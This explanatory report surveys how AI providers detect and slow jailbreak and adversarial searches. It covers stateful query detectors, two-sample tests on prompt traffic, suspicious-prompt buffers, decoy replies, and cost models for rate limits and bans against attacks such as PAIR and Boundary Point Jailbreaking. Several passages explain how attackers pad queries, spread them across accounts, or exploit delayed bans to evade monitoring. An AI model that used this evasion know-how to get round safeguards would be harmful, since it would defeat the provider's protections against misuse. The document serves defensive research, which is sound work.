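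Adding noise also hinders the attacker. Hooda and colleagues found that noisier queries gave a poorer estimate of how to change the image, so each step achieved less. A detector could in principle force attackers to add so much noise that their searches stop working, but the results of Feng and colleagues suggest that Blacklight would flag too many innocent customers before it reached that point.

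### Judging a whole sequence of queries

Blacklight compares each new query with its closest match. An adaptive attacker can keep every pair of queries just far enough apart to avoid detection, but the queries still resemble one another more than unrelated photographs do. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), by a different team from Blacklight's, introduced a detector called QPA that adds up these weaker resemblances.

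QPA links each new query to the most similar earlier one, unless the similarity is too low to be meaningful. Linked queries form a cluster, whose score is the sum of the similarities along its links. Suppose a detector like Blacklight flags similarities above 0.5, and an attacker keeps each query's similarity to the closest earlier one at 0.3. The detector flags none of the queries, but after 100 of them the cluster has a score of 99 × 0.3, or about 30. Two holiday photographs of the same beach would have only one link between them, so their cluster might have a score of 0.4.

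A statistical test picks out clusters with unusually high scores. A small neural network then checks whether the links in those clusters look like those of an attack. Attacks tend to try many variations around one image, take a step and try many more. QPA runs this check only on clusters of more than 15 queries.

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested QPA against the adaptive attacks from Feng and colleagues, using six attacks and four image datasets. The attacks succeeded 4.08% of the time on average against QPA, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA. The highest rate against QPA was 20%, for Square on CIFAR-10. On some images that attack needs fewer than ten queries, so it can finish before QPA has a large enough cluster of queries to classify.

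QPA took about 20 queries on average to detect ordinary attacks, while Blacklight and PIHA took about five, but it raised few false alarms. Its false positive rate averaged 0.04% in a stream where 1% of queries came from attacks. On frames from videos of people's faces, its rate was 0.23%, while Blacklight flagged 31.68% of those frames and PIHA flagged 23.66%.

The low false positive rate depends heavily on the neural network. Without the network, the rate rose to 5.29% in tests with one of the attacks. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained and tested the network on examples of the same attack methods, so an attack with a different pattern might be harder to recognise.

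Li, Zhang and colleagues did not test an attack designed specifically for QPA. The attacks from Feng and colleagues could respond to QPA's rejections, but they were built to evade comparisons between pairs of images, not to disguise the size or shape of a cluster. Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that evasion would be impractical. They calculate that an attacker who stopped at each detection and waited for QPA's daily clearing would need an average of 333 days. An attacker who spread the queries out more would learn less from each one.

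### Looking for trends in the classifier's scores

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a check on how the classifier's scores change across queries. A similarity detector can mistake a security camera for an attacker, because the camera may send hundreds of nearly identical frames. The scores for those frames should mostly vary at random, whereas scores during an attack tend to drift as the attacker uses earlier answers to get closer to a wrong label. The provider can check for this drift even if it shows customers only the labels.

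Their detector, published in June 2026, works in two phases. The first collects similar queries, using hashes like Blacklight's but with coarser rounding and more randomness. Lee and colleagues had found that small, targeted changes to an image could fool Blacklight's hashes with little probing, and the added randomness is meant to make this harder. Once there are at least 15 similar queries, the second phase applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard check for whether values in a series depend on earlier ones. The detector flags the sequence if the test's p-value is below 0.025, meaning that unrelated scores would show a pattern at least this strong less than 2.5% of the time.

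The first phase can collect queries that are only loosely similar because the second phase removes false alarms. This avoids the trade-off that Hooda and colleagues describe, since their formula covers detectors that use similarity alone.

For each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Lee and colleagues tested 100 attack sequences and 300 innocent ones, each 50 queries long. The innocent sequences were random photographs, noisy copies of a single photograph, and successive camera frames. The new detector flagged every attack and no innocent sequences. Blacklight also flagged every attack, but it flagged about two-thirds of the innocent sequences too. When they tuned Blacklight to flag no innocent sequences, it caught only 53 of the attacks on CIFAR-10 and 41 on ImageNet.

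A real camera could be a harder test. Fading daylight and passing cars can make innocent scores drift too, and this drift would be easier to mistake for an attack over thousands of frames than over 50. Lee and colleagues also report a false positive rate of 6% on ImageNet in a mixed stream of queries, but they define it as the share of flagged queries that were innocent. It can't be compared with QPA's 0.04%, which is the share of innocent queries that were flagged.

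The evidence on adaptive attackers is much thinner than QPA's. Lee and colleagues tested only the first phase, using adapted versions of HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack on 20 images from each set. Neither attack succeeded within 50,000 queries, but with so few images, that result is compatible with a true success rate as high as about 14%.

The CIFAR-10 half of this test also looks too easy, because the same two attacks never succeeded against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, although Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98%. The ImageNet half is more convincing, because the attacks beat Blacklight 35% and 55% of the time and still failed against the new detector. Nobody has reported testing the second phase against an attacker who tries to hide the drift in the scores.

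No outside team appears to have published a test of QPA or the 2026 detector. Blacklight also withstood nearly all of its own designers' adaptive attacks, but Feng and colleagues broke it the year after its final paper appeared.

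## Can a provider spot a jailbreak search in a stream of prompts?

Searches for adversarial images tend to produce near-duplicate queries, partly because the finished image has to look like the original. A jailbreak prompt doesn't have to resemble an original, and any wording that gets the information will do, so an attacker can ask for the same forbidden answer in two prompts that don't share a phrase.

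How much the queries resemble one another depends on the search method. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) describes jailbreak searches as streams of slightly modified prompts, which fits Best-of-N better than PAIR. The attacker's goal usually stays the same, though someone who wants a universal jailbreak may test one piece of text on many different harmful requests. Failed attempts may also trigger flags.

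Innocent prompts are also more repetitive than innocent photographs. A company that builds a tutoring app on a language model may put the same page of instructions before every pupil's question. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, gives the example of hundreds of students asking a chatbot about the same problems before a homework deadline. A detector like Blacklight, which needs only one close match with an earlier query, could flag many of these prompts.

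Older detectors designed for images have transferred badly to text. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested two of them on model copying, in which someone trains an imitation of a model on its answers to many queries. Neither could tell attackers from innocent users. PRADA, which examines the distances between an account's queries, flagged 49.0% of attackers' streams and 51.6% of innocent users'. SEAT, which looks for pairs of similar queries, flagged 15.0% of attackers and 14.3% of innocent users. Such detectors might do better against Best-of-N, because it repeats a request and copying doesn't have to.

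### Comparing a window of traffic with normal traffic

A provider can check whether a whole batch of prompts looks like normal traffic, instead of looking for similar pairs. This is a two-sample test, which estimates whether two samples could have come from the same source. One sample is ordinary past traffic, and the other is a window of current traffic, such as an account's last 1,500 queries.

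Liu and colleagues turn each prompt into an embedding that represents its meaning, and compare the two samples with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD²(*X*, *Y*) = mean of *k*(*x*, *x′*) + mean of *k*(*y*, *y′*) − 2 × mean of *k*(*x*, *y*)

Here *X* is the normal sample and *Y* is the window. The function *k*(*a*, *b*) = exp(−‖*a* − *b*‖² / 2σ²) measures the similarity of two embeddings. It equals 1 when they are identical and approaches 0 as the distance between them grows, with σ setting how quickly it falls. The first two means are taken over pairs of different prompts within one sample, and the third over pairs with one prompt from each.

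Suppose normal prompts have an average similarity of 0.3 to one another. If the window also holds normal prompts, all three means are about 0.3, and MMD² is about 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0. If the window holds only rewrites of one harmful request, their average similarity might be 0.8 to one another and 0.2 to normal prompts. MMD² is then 0.3 + 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.7.

Normal queries dilute this signal quickly. If a share ρ of the window comes from the attacker and the rest is normal, MMD² falls on average to ρ² times its value for a window of pure attack. At a share of 5%, the 0.7 in the example becomes 0.7 × 0.0025, or less than 0.002. Random differences between normal windows shrink roughly in inverse proportion to window size, so if an attacker halves their share of the traffic, the provider needs a window about four times as large to have the same chance of detection.

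Liu and colleagues set their alarm threshold without examples of attacks. They calculated MMD² for pairs of normal samples and used the 95th percentile as the threshold. They compared each new window with 20 normal samples and raised an alarm if the average MMD² exceeded the threshold. The false alarm rate was lower than the expected 5%, probably because an average of 20 comparisons varies less than a single one.

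They tested the detector on 14 pairings of copying queries with normal ones, such as film reviews or medical questions from real chatbot users. Each window held 1,500 queries. The table compares the detector with Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far queries lie from typical ones.

| Attacker's share of the window | Windows flagged by MMD | Windows flagged by Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
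| 0% (false alarms) | 0.3% | 14.2% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 100% | 91.9% |
| 50% | 100% | 99.0% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Smaller windows made diluted attacks much harder to detect. On five of the pairings, when attackers sent 5% of the queries, MMD flagged 74.4% of windows of 1,500 queries but only 1.2% of windows of 100. When attackers sent at least half of the queries, it flagged nearly every window at all the sizes tested.

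The test also needs a clean record of normal traffic. When attack queries made up 1% of that record, the test detected only 31.0% of attacks at the 5% level, down from 59.7%. When attack queries made up 5% of the record, the test flagged 62.7% of innocent windows, because traffic without an attack now looked unusual.

### The same test on real chat traffic

Khilar tried an MMD detector on messier traffic and got much weaker results. He used about a million English messages from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The messages came from 98,331 anonymised internet addresses, and he treated each address as an account. He then added 50 colluding accounts to each test week, which together sent about 1,640 copying queries. Each colluding account sent no more queries than a typical user, so none stood out by volume.

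The MMD detector raised alarms in 60% of weeks when the accounts copied answers to maths problems and in 32% when they copied answers to programming problems. It also raised false alarms in 11.6% of weeks, although Khilar had aimed for 1%. The colluders made up at least 14% of the accounts, and Liu and colleagues' detector rarely failed at that share.

Changes in normal traffic over time explain part of the gap. Liu and colleagues drew their normal windows at random from the same collections as their reference samples, so the two always matched, but real users' interests shift from week to week. Thresholds that Khilar set once, using early weeks, caused false alarms in 12% of later weeks.

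Khilar's own monitor compares accounts instead of individual queries. It summarises the topics of an account's queries for the week as a list of numbers, *y*, which measures how they differ from the previous four weeks' traffic. In its most robust version, it then compares each pair of accounts:

*R* = (*y*₁ · *y*₂) / (‖*y*₁‖ ‖*y*₂‖)

*R* is close to 1 if the two accounts differ from normal traffic in the same direction, and close to 0 if their differences are unrelated. The monitor finds the group of accounts whose differences are most strongly related and raises an alarm if that group stands out more than comparable groups did in past weeks.

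This comparison makes it harder to hide an attack among innocent queries. Padding an account with ordinary questions might halve its difference from normal traffic, from (2, 1) to (1, 0.5), but the direction stays the same, and *R* does not depend on length. A simpler version of the monitor that took length into account missed the padded accounts.

Khilar had designed the monitor while looking at results from the same 24 weeks he tested it on, which can make a detector look better than it is. He therefore froze the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks.

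| Traffic in the later weeks | Simpler version raised an alarm | Direction-only version raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Copying campaign | 86% | 100% |
| Copying campaign, half of it innocent queries | 0% | 57% |
| Campaign designed to be as hard to detect as possible | 0% | 4% |
| Innocent benchmark run from ten accounts | 87% | 100% |
| Innocent benchmark run from three accounts | 88% | 34% |

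The monitor's main weakness is that it detects groups of accounts that ask about the same unusual things, whether they are stealing a model or evaluating one. This is why it raised alarms on innocent benchmark runs. Khilar argues that a provider can detect a campaign only if it stands out more than that week's most distinctive group of ordinary users.

He also derives a limit on any test based on queries alone. Suppose an innocent group whose queries look just like the campaign's appears in a fraction π of weeks. A test with a false-alarm rate of α can then detect the campaign with probability at most α/π. If such a group appears in one week out of ten and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, it can catch at most 10% of campaigns. A better algorithm wouldn't raise this limit, because the two groups' queries look the same.

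The direction-only version's detection rate dropped from 98% to 32% when a campaign built up gradually during the weeks used to set the threshold. This matches what Liu and colleagues found when attack queries contaminated their record of normal traffic.

These tests were also easier than real monitoring because colluders made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each window, whereas 50 colluders among 100,000 accounts would be only 0.05%. At shares of 2.5% or below, Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns reliably while keeping false alarms near the intended rate. He also left out accounts with fewer than ten queries a week, which a patient attacker might use.

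The monitor was more useful once other evidence had identified some of the colluding accounts. Given 30% of the colluders, the method found 96% to 100% of them, although Khilar supplied the campaign's size and chose the thresholds with hindsight.

### What carries over to jailbreak search

A jailbreak search should be easier to recognise than copying in some respects, because it involves repeated requests for something harmful, whereas copying mostly uses ordinary requests. The provider can therefore count flagged prompts as well as compare topics, which neither Khilar nor Liu and colleagues did. A search with one goal may also differ more from normal traffic than a copying campaign that covers a whole subject.

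PAIR is harder to find because it sends so few queries, at most 90 per request. If those arrived among a million others, the ρ² rule would cut the signal by a factor of more than 100 million, so a provider would have to test each account separately. A PAIR run that filled most of an account's last 100 queries might then stand out, because MMD flagged nearly all windows of that size when attackers supplied at least half of the queries.

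A virologist's account might also stand out, because MMD measures how unusual a set of queries is, and one person's questions naturally cluster around a job or hobby. Liu and colleagues sampled their innocent windows at random from a pool of queries, so their false positive rate of 0.3% is weak evidence of how often the test would flag individual customers.

Timing matters as well. In Khilar's analysis, the best possible test needs on average about

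ln(1/α) / *D* weeks

to detect a continuing campaign, where *D* measures how much one week's evidence differs between traffic with and without it. For α = 1% and *D* = 0.5, that is 4.6 / 0.5, or about nine weeks. Copying campaigns can last that long, but a PAIR search can finish in an afternoon. Weekly monitoring is better suited to searches like Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which needed hundreds of thousands of queries.

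Hiding also seems to hurt a jailbreaker less than it hurts someone copying a model. In Khilar's tests, copying campaigns that escaped every detector improved a small imitation model's school maths at most 42% as much as a detectable campaign did. When Liu and colleagues chose copying queries that looked more normal, detection at the 5% level dropped from 84% to 70%, but the imitation's accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to 67.4%. Padding a jailbreak search with innocent queries makes it slower and more expensive, but doesn't make the resulting jailbreak worse. An alarm after the search has succeeded may also come too late, because the attacker can use the jailbreak from another account.

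*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, an ICML 2026 paper, applies a two-sample test to jailbreaks directly. It follows a call for batch-level monitoring from the team behind Boundary Point Jailbreaking. The test uses the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while reading a prompt, which a provider can record but customers can't see. Like the MMD detector, the test needs only a sample of attack-free traffic, and it also identifies the features that make a window unusual.

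On a collection of jailbreak prompts for Llama 3, the test detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. The prompts fell into two groups with very different hidden states: direct requests, and requests wrapped in elaborate text. A detector that looks for a single jailbreak pattern could therefore miss one group. A live search also contains many failed attempts, so the hidden states its prompts produce might differ from those of known jailbreaks.

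*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) uses hidden states to look for new jailbreak methods. Its detector calculates how unusual each prompt would be for every known method and combines the results over time. It raises an alarm only when the prompts fit no known method, so a switch between known methods doesn't trigger it. This could alert a provider to an unfamiliar method, but staff would still have to work out which accounts were responsible.

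### Keeping a user's most suspicious prompts

Judging items one at a time can miss an attack in which each item is harmless on its own. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI models to answer harmful questions using only individually harmless examples.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) studied a similar problem with ordinary prompts in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. In a decomposition attack, someone splits a harmful task into innocent-looking questions and combines the answers using a weaker model without safeguards. Brown and colleagues cite people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and asked a model for cover letters and interview answers. None of the requests looked harmful alone.

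Decomposition doesn't require the attacker to find a prompt that defeats a refusal, so it isn't jailbreak search, but attackers may turn to it when jailbreaks stop working. With 12 queries per question, PAIR got correct answers from GPT-5 to 13.3% of 50 harmful biology questions, while decomposition got correct answers to 50.6%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused less often, PAIR did slightly better than decomposition. A detector that looks for repeated failed attempts would find little in a decomposition attack.

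Brown and colleagues compared two ways of storing a user's queries. The simpler one keeps the most recent queries, up to the number a monitoring model can process at once, which they assumed was about 30. An attacker can defeat it by sending enough harmless queries to push the harmful ones out.

Their alternative, the stateful buffer, keeps the most suspicious queries instead:

1. A safety classifier gives each prompt a score for how harmful it looks.
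2. The detector stores the user's 30 highest-scoring prompts, however long ago they arrived.
3. When a new query comes in, a language model reads the stored prompts together and judges whether the user is harmful.
4. If it decides that the user is harmful, the provider refuses all further requests from that user.

Brown and colleagues measured performance with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. When Llama-3-70B judged decomposition prompts, the buffer raised its AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. For a smaller safety classifier trained on examples of the attack, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The buffer seems to need a model that can recognise a pattern across many prompts.

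Adding innocent queries still weakened the detector, because some innocent prompts look suspicious by chance. If the classifier gives high scores to 5% of innocent prompts, 400 innocent prompts will supply about 20 of the 30 prompts in the buffer. The harmful user's buffer then looks much like that of an innocent user who has sent as many queries.

When Brown and colleagues set the detector to catch 90% of harmful cases, more than four out of five of its flags were wrong. That share was about the same whether one query in ten was harmful or one in 4,000. A detector that judged each prompt on its own did much worse at the lower rates, where almost none of its flags were right. The innocent users in these tests were unusually hard to tell from attackers, because their prompts came from questions about hazardous biology that models normally answer. Ordinary customers would probably trigger fewer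 false alarms.

The buffer should work better against jailbreak search than against decomposition, because failed jailbreaks are more likely to look harmful. Before special training, the smaller classifier had an AUC of 0.71 on jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on decomposition prompts. Training on examples of each attack raised these to 0.89 and 0.76. Brown and colleagues also tested the buffer on users who sent PAIR prompts, and it again did better than judging each prompt on its own. But they built these users from randomly sampled prompts, so the test doesn't show how early the detector would act in a real search.

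The buffer also depends on linking a user's queries to one account. Anthropic's Clio system groups millions of conversation snippets across users to reveal coordinated abuse, but Brown and colleagues note that it has no published detection rates.

Reading earlier messages in a conversation can help a detector avoid false alarms as well as catch attacks. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) compares a detector that reads only the user's latest message with one that also reads the earlier ones. Both flagged a conversation if any turn in it looked harmful. Adding the history cut the share of innocent conversations flagged from 51% to 22% and the share of attacks missed from 6.3% to 4.2%. A 22% false positive rate would still be far too high for automatic bans.

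### Defences that change during the search

A provider doesn't have to identify an attacker to make a search harder. It can also use each failed attempt to strengthen the defence.

Kaneko and colleagues use a small language model to rewrite every prompt before it reaches the main model. The rewrites are meant to make harmless requests clearer and expose the intent of harmful ones. When the main model refuses a request, the system treats the request as harmful and trains the rewriter to make similar refusals more likely. It updates the rewriter every five prompts. The system acts as a stateful defence without a conventional query store because the rewriter's weights retain what it has learned from past queries.

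A long run of similar prompts could push these updates too far in one direction. The system therefore splits each update *g* into a part *g*∥ that points the same way as recent updates and a part *g*⊥ that is new. It then applies

*g′* = λ*g*∥ + *g*⊥

with λ = 0.01, so repeated lessons have only 1% of their usual effect. Removing this step raised attack success on Llama 3 by 10.9 percentage points.

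The table shows success rates as judged by Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. Because the attacks ran against the defended models, they could adapt to the changes.

| Model and attack | No defence | Rewriter without updates | Rewriter with updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, PAIR | 69% | 43% | 30% |
| GPT-4o mini, Tree of Attacks | 62% | 41% | 24% |
| Llama 3 70B, PAIR | 98% | 61% | 31% |
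| Llama 3 70B, Tree of Attacks | 91% | 45% | 32% |

Updating the rewriter clearly helped, but about a quarter to a third of the attacks still succeeded. The rewriter did not make answers to harmless questions worse, and on one measure it slightly improved them. However, constant retraining takes extra computing power, and the system learns only from prompts that the model refuses. Franco found that successful searches usually take just one or two rounds, which would give the rewriter little to learn from. None of the five attacks was designed to exploit the updates, for example by provoking refusals that would teach the rewriter to block innocent requests.

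Another approach is to stop refusals from helping the attacker. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, examined 100 PAIR attacks that eventually got past an input filter. 12% succeeded on the first step, 36% had succeeded by the third, 80% by the fourth and all by the fifth. Repeated guessing alone would have produced some of this increase.

ProAct, first released in October 2025, replaces refusals with decoys. When the main model refuses a request, another model writes a harmless reply that looks like a successful jailbreak. A third model checks whether the decoy is convincing and sends it back for changes if it isn't. If the attacker's program accepts the decoy as a success, it stops searching.

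On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, ProAct cut PAIR's success rate from 57% to 3% on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and from 58% to 1% on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. It was less effective against X-Teaming, an attack that works through a whole conversation. X-Teaming's success rate dropped from 100% to 52% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 54% to 29% on GPT-5 mini. ProAct brought the success rate below 5% in 48 of the 96 combinations of model, attack and test set.

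Decoys worked well alongside a filter on the model's output. With the filter alone, X-Teaming succeeded against GPT-4.1 mini 8% to 26% of the time, depending on the test set, and adding ProAct reduced this to between 0% and 2%. A filter alone has to catch every harmful reply, whereas one early detection can be enough if the decoy ends the search.

ProAct's success depends on fooling the program that judges the attacker's results. Many of its decoys are meaningless strings falsely labelled as encoded answers, and a person who examined one could discover that it contains nothing useful. Zhao and colleagues found that the decoys also fooled stronger judging models, but reported no tests against attackers who expect decoys. Such attackers can check apparent successes more carefully and continue the search.

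Decoys could also mislead innocent people. ProAct reacts to any safety refusal, so if the model wrongly refused a nurse's question about overdoses, the nurse could receive a fake answer instead of a plain refusal. Zhao and colleagues found no loss of performance on a test of following instructions, but the test's harmless tasks give the model little reason to refuse. The extra computation deterred Li and colleagues from using false answers in Blacklight, but in ProAct it falls mostly on refused requests. ProAct added about 374 input tokens and 3 output tokens to a harmless request, compared with about 1,476 and 814 to a malicious one.

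Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks*, combine decoys with a memory of earlier attempts. Their system adds up the suspicion from each turn of a conversation, giving older turns less weight:

*S*ₜ = σ(*F*(*x*ₜ) + λ*F*(*x*ₜ₋₁) + λ²*F*(*x*ₜ₋₂) + …)

*F* is the suspicion raised by one prompt, λ controls how quickly old evidence fades, and σ here converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. As the score rises, the system delays its replies more and makes them vaguer, and its decoys become more elaborate if the attacker persists.

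They tested it on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, using 5,200 adversarial samples that simulate escalating attacks. Attack success was 69% lower on average than with other defences, and attackers used about three times as many tokens. The extra tokens alone would deter few people, given how cheap a Best-of-N search can be.

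## How far do rate limits and bans raise the cost of a large search?

A provider can make a jailbreak search slower and more expensive without recognising it as a search. Rate limits slow every account down, and bans force anyone who sets off too many flags to keep finding new accounts. The effect depends on the size of the search. Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ), which the UK's AI Security Institute published in February 2026, needs hundreds of thousands of queries, so it is a good case for working out the cost.

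BPJ searches for a prefix, a piece of text that stops a safety classifier from flagging the harmful question after it. Davies and colleagues used it on two systems that guard against biological misuse: OpenAI's classifier for GPT-5 prompts, as it stood on 6–7 November 2025, and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which were protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 27 November. The search program saw only whether each query was flagged. It found universal jailbreaks for both systems, and these worked on questions not used in the search.

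| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of the queries | $330 | $210 |
| Average score without the prefix | 0% | 0% |
| Average score with the prefix | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best score in 50 tries per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |
| Average score with the prefix and follow-up prompting | 68% | – |

The scores measure how many specific technical details an answer contained. The averages leave out empty replies, so they overstate what an attacker would get from a typical attempt. The two systems also faced different sets of questions, so the scores don't show which was weaker.

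The low prices include only the cost of the queries, because the test accounts were exempt from bans. OpenAI has said it switched off some mitigations and enforcement for the institute's testers so that they could examine parts of its system separately. Davies and colleagues note that ordinary accounts would probably have been banned after repeated flags.

BPJ also got past only the classifiers, so the team added a simple human-found jailbreak to get past the main model's own refusals. Developing BPJ took months of research, and according to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. An attacker starting from the published paper would therefore spend far more on skilled work than on queries.

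### How the classifiers had fared against people

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on artificial examples based on a written "constitution" of what to allow and block. Before BPJ, it had tested them mainly by paying people to try to break them. In the first test, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks*. Nobody got answers to more than five of the ten forbidden questions, but Anthropic acknowledged that the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run.

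In a later public test, participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats over seven days, with rewards of up to $15,000. Four participants got harmful answers to the eight target questions, one of them with a fully universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of the system. The paper counts a jailbreak as high-risk if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

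| System | Test queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Queries per jailbreak | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 695,000 | 13 | about 53,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | about 114,000 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

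A probe is a very small detector that reads the model's hidden states. It takes almost no extra computation to run because the model has already computed those states, so the newest system needs about a fortieth of the extra computing power that the second system needs.

The evidence that the newest system is also the hardest to break is weaker than it appears from the table, because it rests on a single jailbreak. If that system were no better than the third, 198,000 queries would produce at most one jailbreak about 48% of the time, and if it were no better than the first, about 12% of the time. Expert testers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

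Anthropic was still testing the newest system alongside Sonnet 4.5's existing safeguards in December 2025, so the BPJ attack in November was probably run against an earlier version.

Human testers of the newest system made about 198,000 attempts in 1,736 hours, or roughly two a minute. At that pace, the 660,000 queries in the BPJ search would have taken about 5,800 hours. A provider can therefore set a rate limit that slows a program but that few people typing by hand would reach.

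### Time under a rate limit

The time a search takes is

time = *N* / (*r* × *k*)

where *N* is the number of queries, *r* is the rate limit per account and *k* is the number of accounts working at once. The table assumes that the search still needs 660,000 queries, that every account sends at the limit day and night, and that no account loses access. The limits of 60 and 10 queries a minute are illustrative.

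| Rate limit per account | One account | Ten accounts | 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 a minute | 7.6 days | 18 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 10 a minute | 46 days | 4.6 days | 11 hours |

For the GPT-5 search, one account would need 9.3 days at the higher limit and 56 days at the lower one.

A rate limit alone adds almost nothing to the attacker's bill, and a patient attacker can wait. The delay mainly gives the provider more time to notice the search. With weekly monitoring, an 11-hour search could finish between two checks, while a 46-day search would go through several.

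A very slow search can also outlast the provider's records. The blogger thezvi points out in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that customers must accept 30-day data retention to use Claude Fable 5. A detector that kept queries for the same 30 days would hold only about two-thirds of a 46-day search at any time. That would still be 432,000 queries, so deleting the oldest ones would do little to hide the search.

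### The price of a ban

Bans add a cost that waiting can't avoid. If a share *f* of the queries triggers flags, *B* flags bring a ban, and a new account costs *p*, then

accounts used = *N* × *f* / *B*

added cost = *p* × *N* × *f* / *B*

Suppose that:

- half of the 660,000 queries trigger flags;
- the provider bans an account at its 100th flag, without delay;
- each new account costs $10;
- the attacker can continue on a new account from where the last one stopped.

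The search then triggers 330,000 flags and uses up 3,300 accounts, which cost $33,000, or 100 times the price of the queries. Under the same assumptions, the GPT-5 search uses up 4,000 accounts, which cost $40,000.

All four assumptions are guesses. Davies and colleagues say only that the number of flags is large. Assuming that half of the queries trigger a flag is a reasonable starting point, because a yes-or-no reply gives a search the most information when both answers are equally likely. Even if every query triggered a flag, the cost would only double.

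The price of an account could vary much more, since it depends on how hard the provider makes it to sign up repeatedly.

The provider chooses the ban threshold, and the cost changes in proportion to it:

| Flags before a ban | Queries per account | Accounts used | Cost at $10 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 330,000 | $3.3 million |
| 10 | 20 | 33,000 | $330,000 |
| 100 | 200 | 3,300 | $33,000 |
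| 1,000 | 2,000 | 330 | $3,300 |

A threshold well below 100 flags might be practical. The newest Constitutional Classifiers refuse about one in 2,000 queries in real traffic, so a search that triggers flags on half its queries is flagged at 1,000 times that rate. At the average rate, a customer would send about 20,000 queries before reaching ten flags. A biologist could reach ten much sooner, though, because flags aren't spread evenly among customers.

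An immediate ban also makes the rate limit nearly irrelevant. An attacker who has to buy 3,300 accounts anyway can run them all at once. At 10 queries a minute per account, the search would take 20 minutes.

### Late bans are much cheaper for the attacker

The assumption that matters most is the one about delay. If the ban comes some time *D* after the last flag needed, the account keeps working in the meantime and sends about

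*B* / *f* + *r* × *D*

queries in total. The next table keeps the threshold at 100 flags and the price at $10 per account.

| Delay before the ban | Accounts used at 60 queries a minute | Accounts used at 10 queries a minute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,300 ($33,000) | 3,300 ($33,000) |
| One hour | 174 ($1,740) | 825 ($8,250) |
| One day | 8 ($80) | 46 ($460) |

If bans take effect after one day and each account is limited to 60 queries a minute, the attacker pays about $80 for accounts, compared with $33,000 if bans are immediate. With immediate bans, accounts would have to cost about 2 cents each to bring the total down to $80. Lowering the ban threshold doesn't help if the ban is late. With a one-day delay, the attacker still needs eight accounts even if a single flag triggers a ban.

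Rate limits matter when bans are slow, because they determine how many queries an account can send before it loses access. When bans are delayed by a day, lowering the limit from 60 to 10 queries a minute makes the attacker use almost six times as many accounts, but it doesn't change the number of accounts when bans are immediate.

A provider that already runs a safety classifier can count each account's flags as they happen, so it can act on a simple threshold with little delay. Bans that depend on patterns across accounts are harder to make quickly. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* recommends batch-level monitoring, which some of the detectors that compare many queries could provide. But *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies attempts to copy models through their answers, concludes that existing batch-level defences probably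 detect attacks only in hindsight. Attackers reportedly use many accounts in different locations, which makes it hard to tell quickly which queries are part of the same attack.

### Trading flags for queries

An attacker could also try to trigger fewer flags, as Debenedetti and colleagues did with image filters. This has a cost, because a reply that is nearly always the same tells the search program little. The most information that a yes-or-no reply can carry, in bits, is

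*H*(*f*) = −*f* log₂ *f* − (1 − *f*) log₂(1 − *f*)

When half the queries trigger flags, *H* is 1. When 10% do, *H* is 0.47, so the same search would need about 1.4 million queries to collect as much information. But it would trigger about 141,000 flags instead of 330,000, and use up about 1,400 accounts instead of 3,300.

At a flag share of 1%, the search would need about 8.2 million queries and 820 accounts. Even without a ban, one account sending 60 queries a minute would take 95 days to send that many queries, which is a reason to use rate limits and bans together.

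The calculation assumes that the search uses the available information equally well whatever share of its queries is flagged. BPJ depends on finding queries near the point where the classifier changes its answer, so a real attempt to avoid flags could be less efficient than the calculation assumes.

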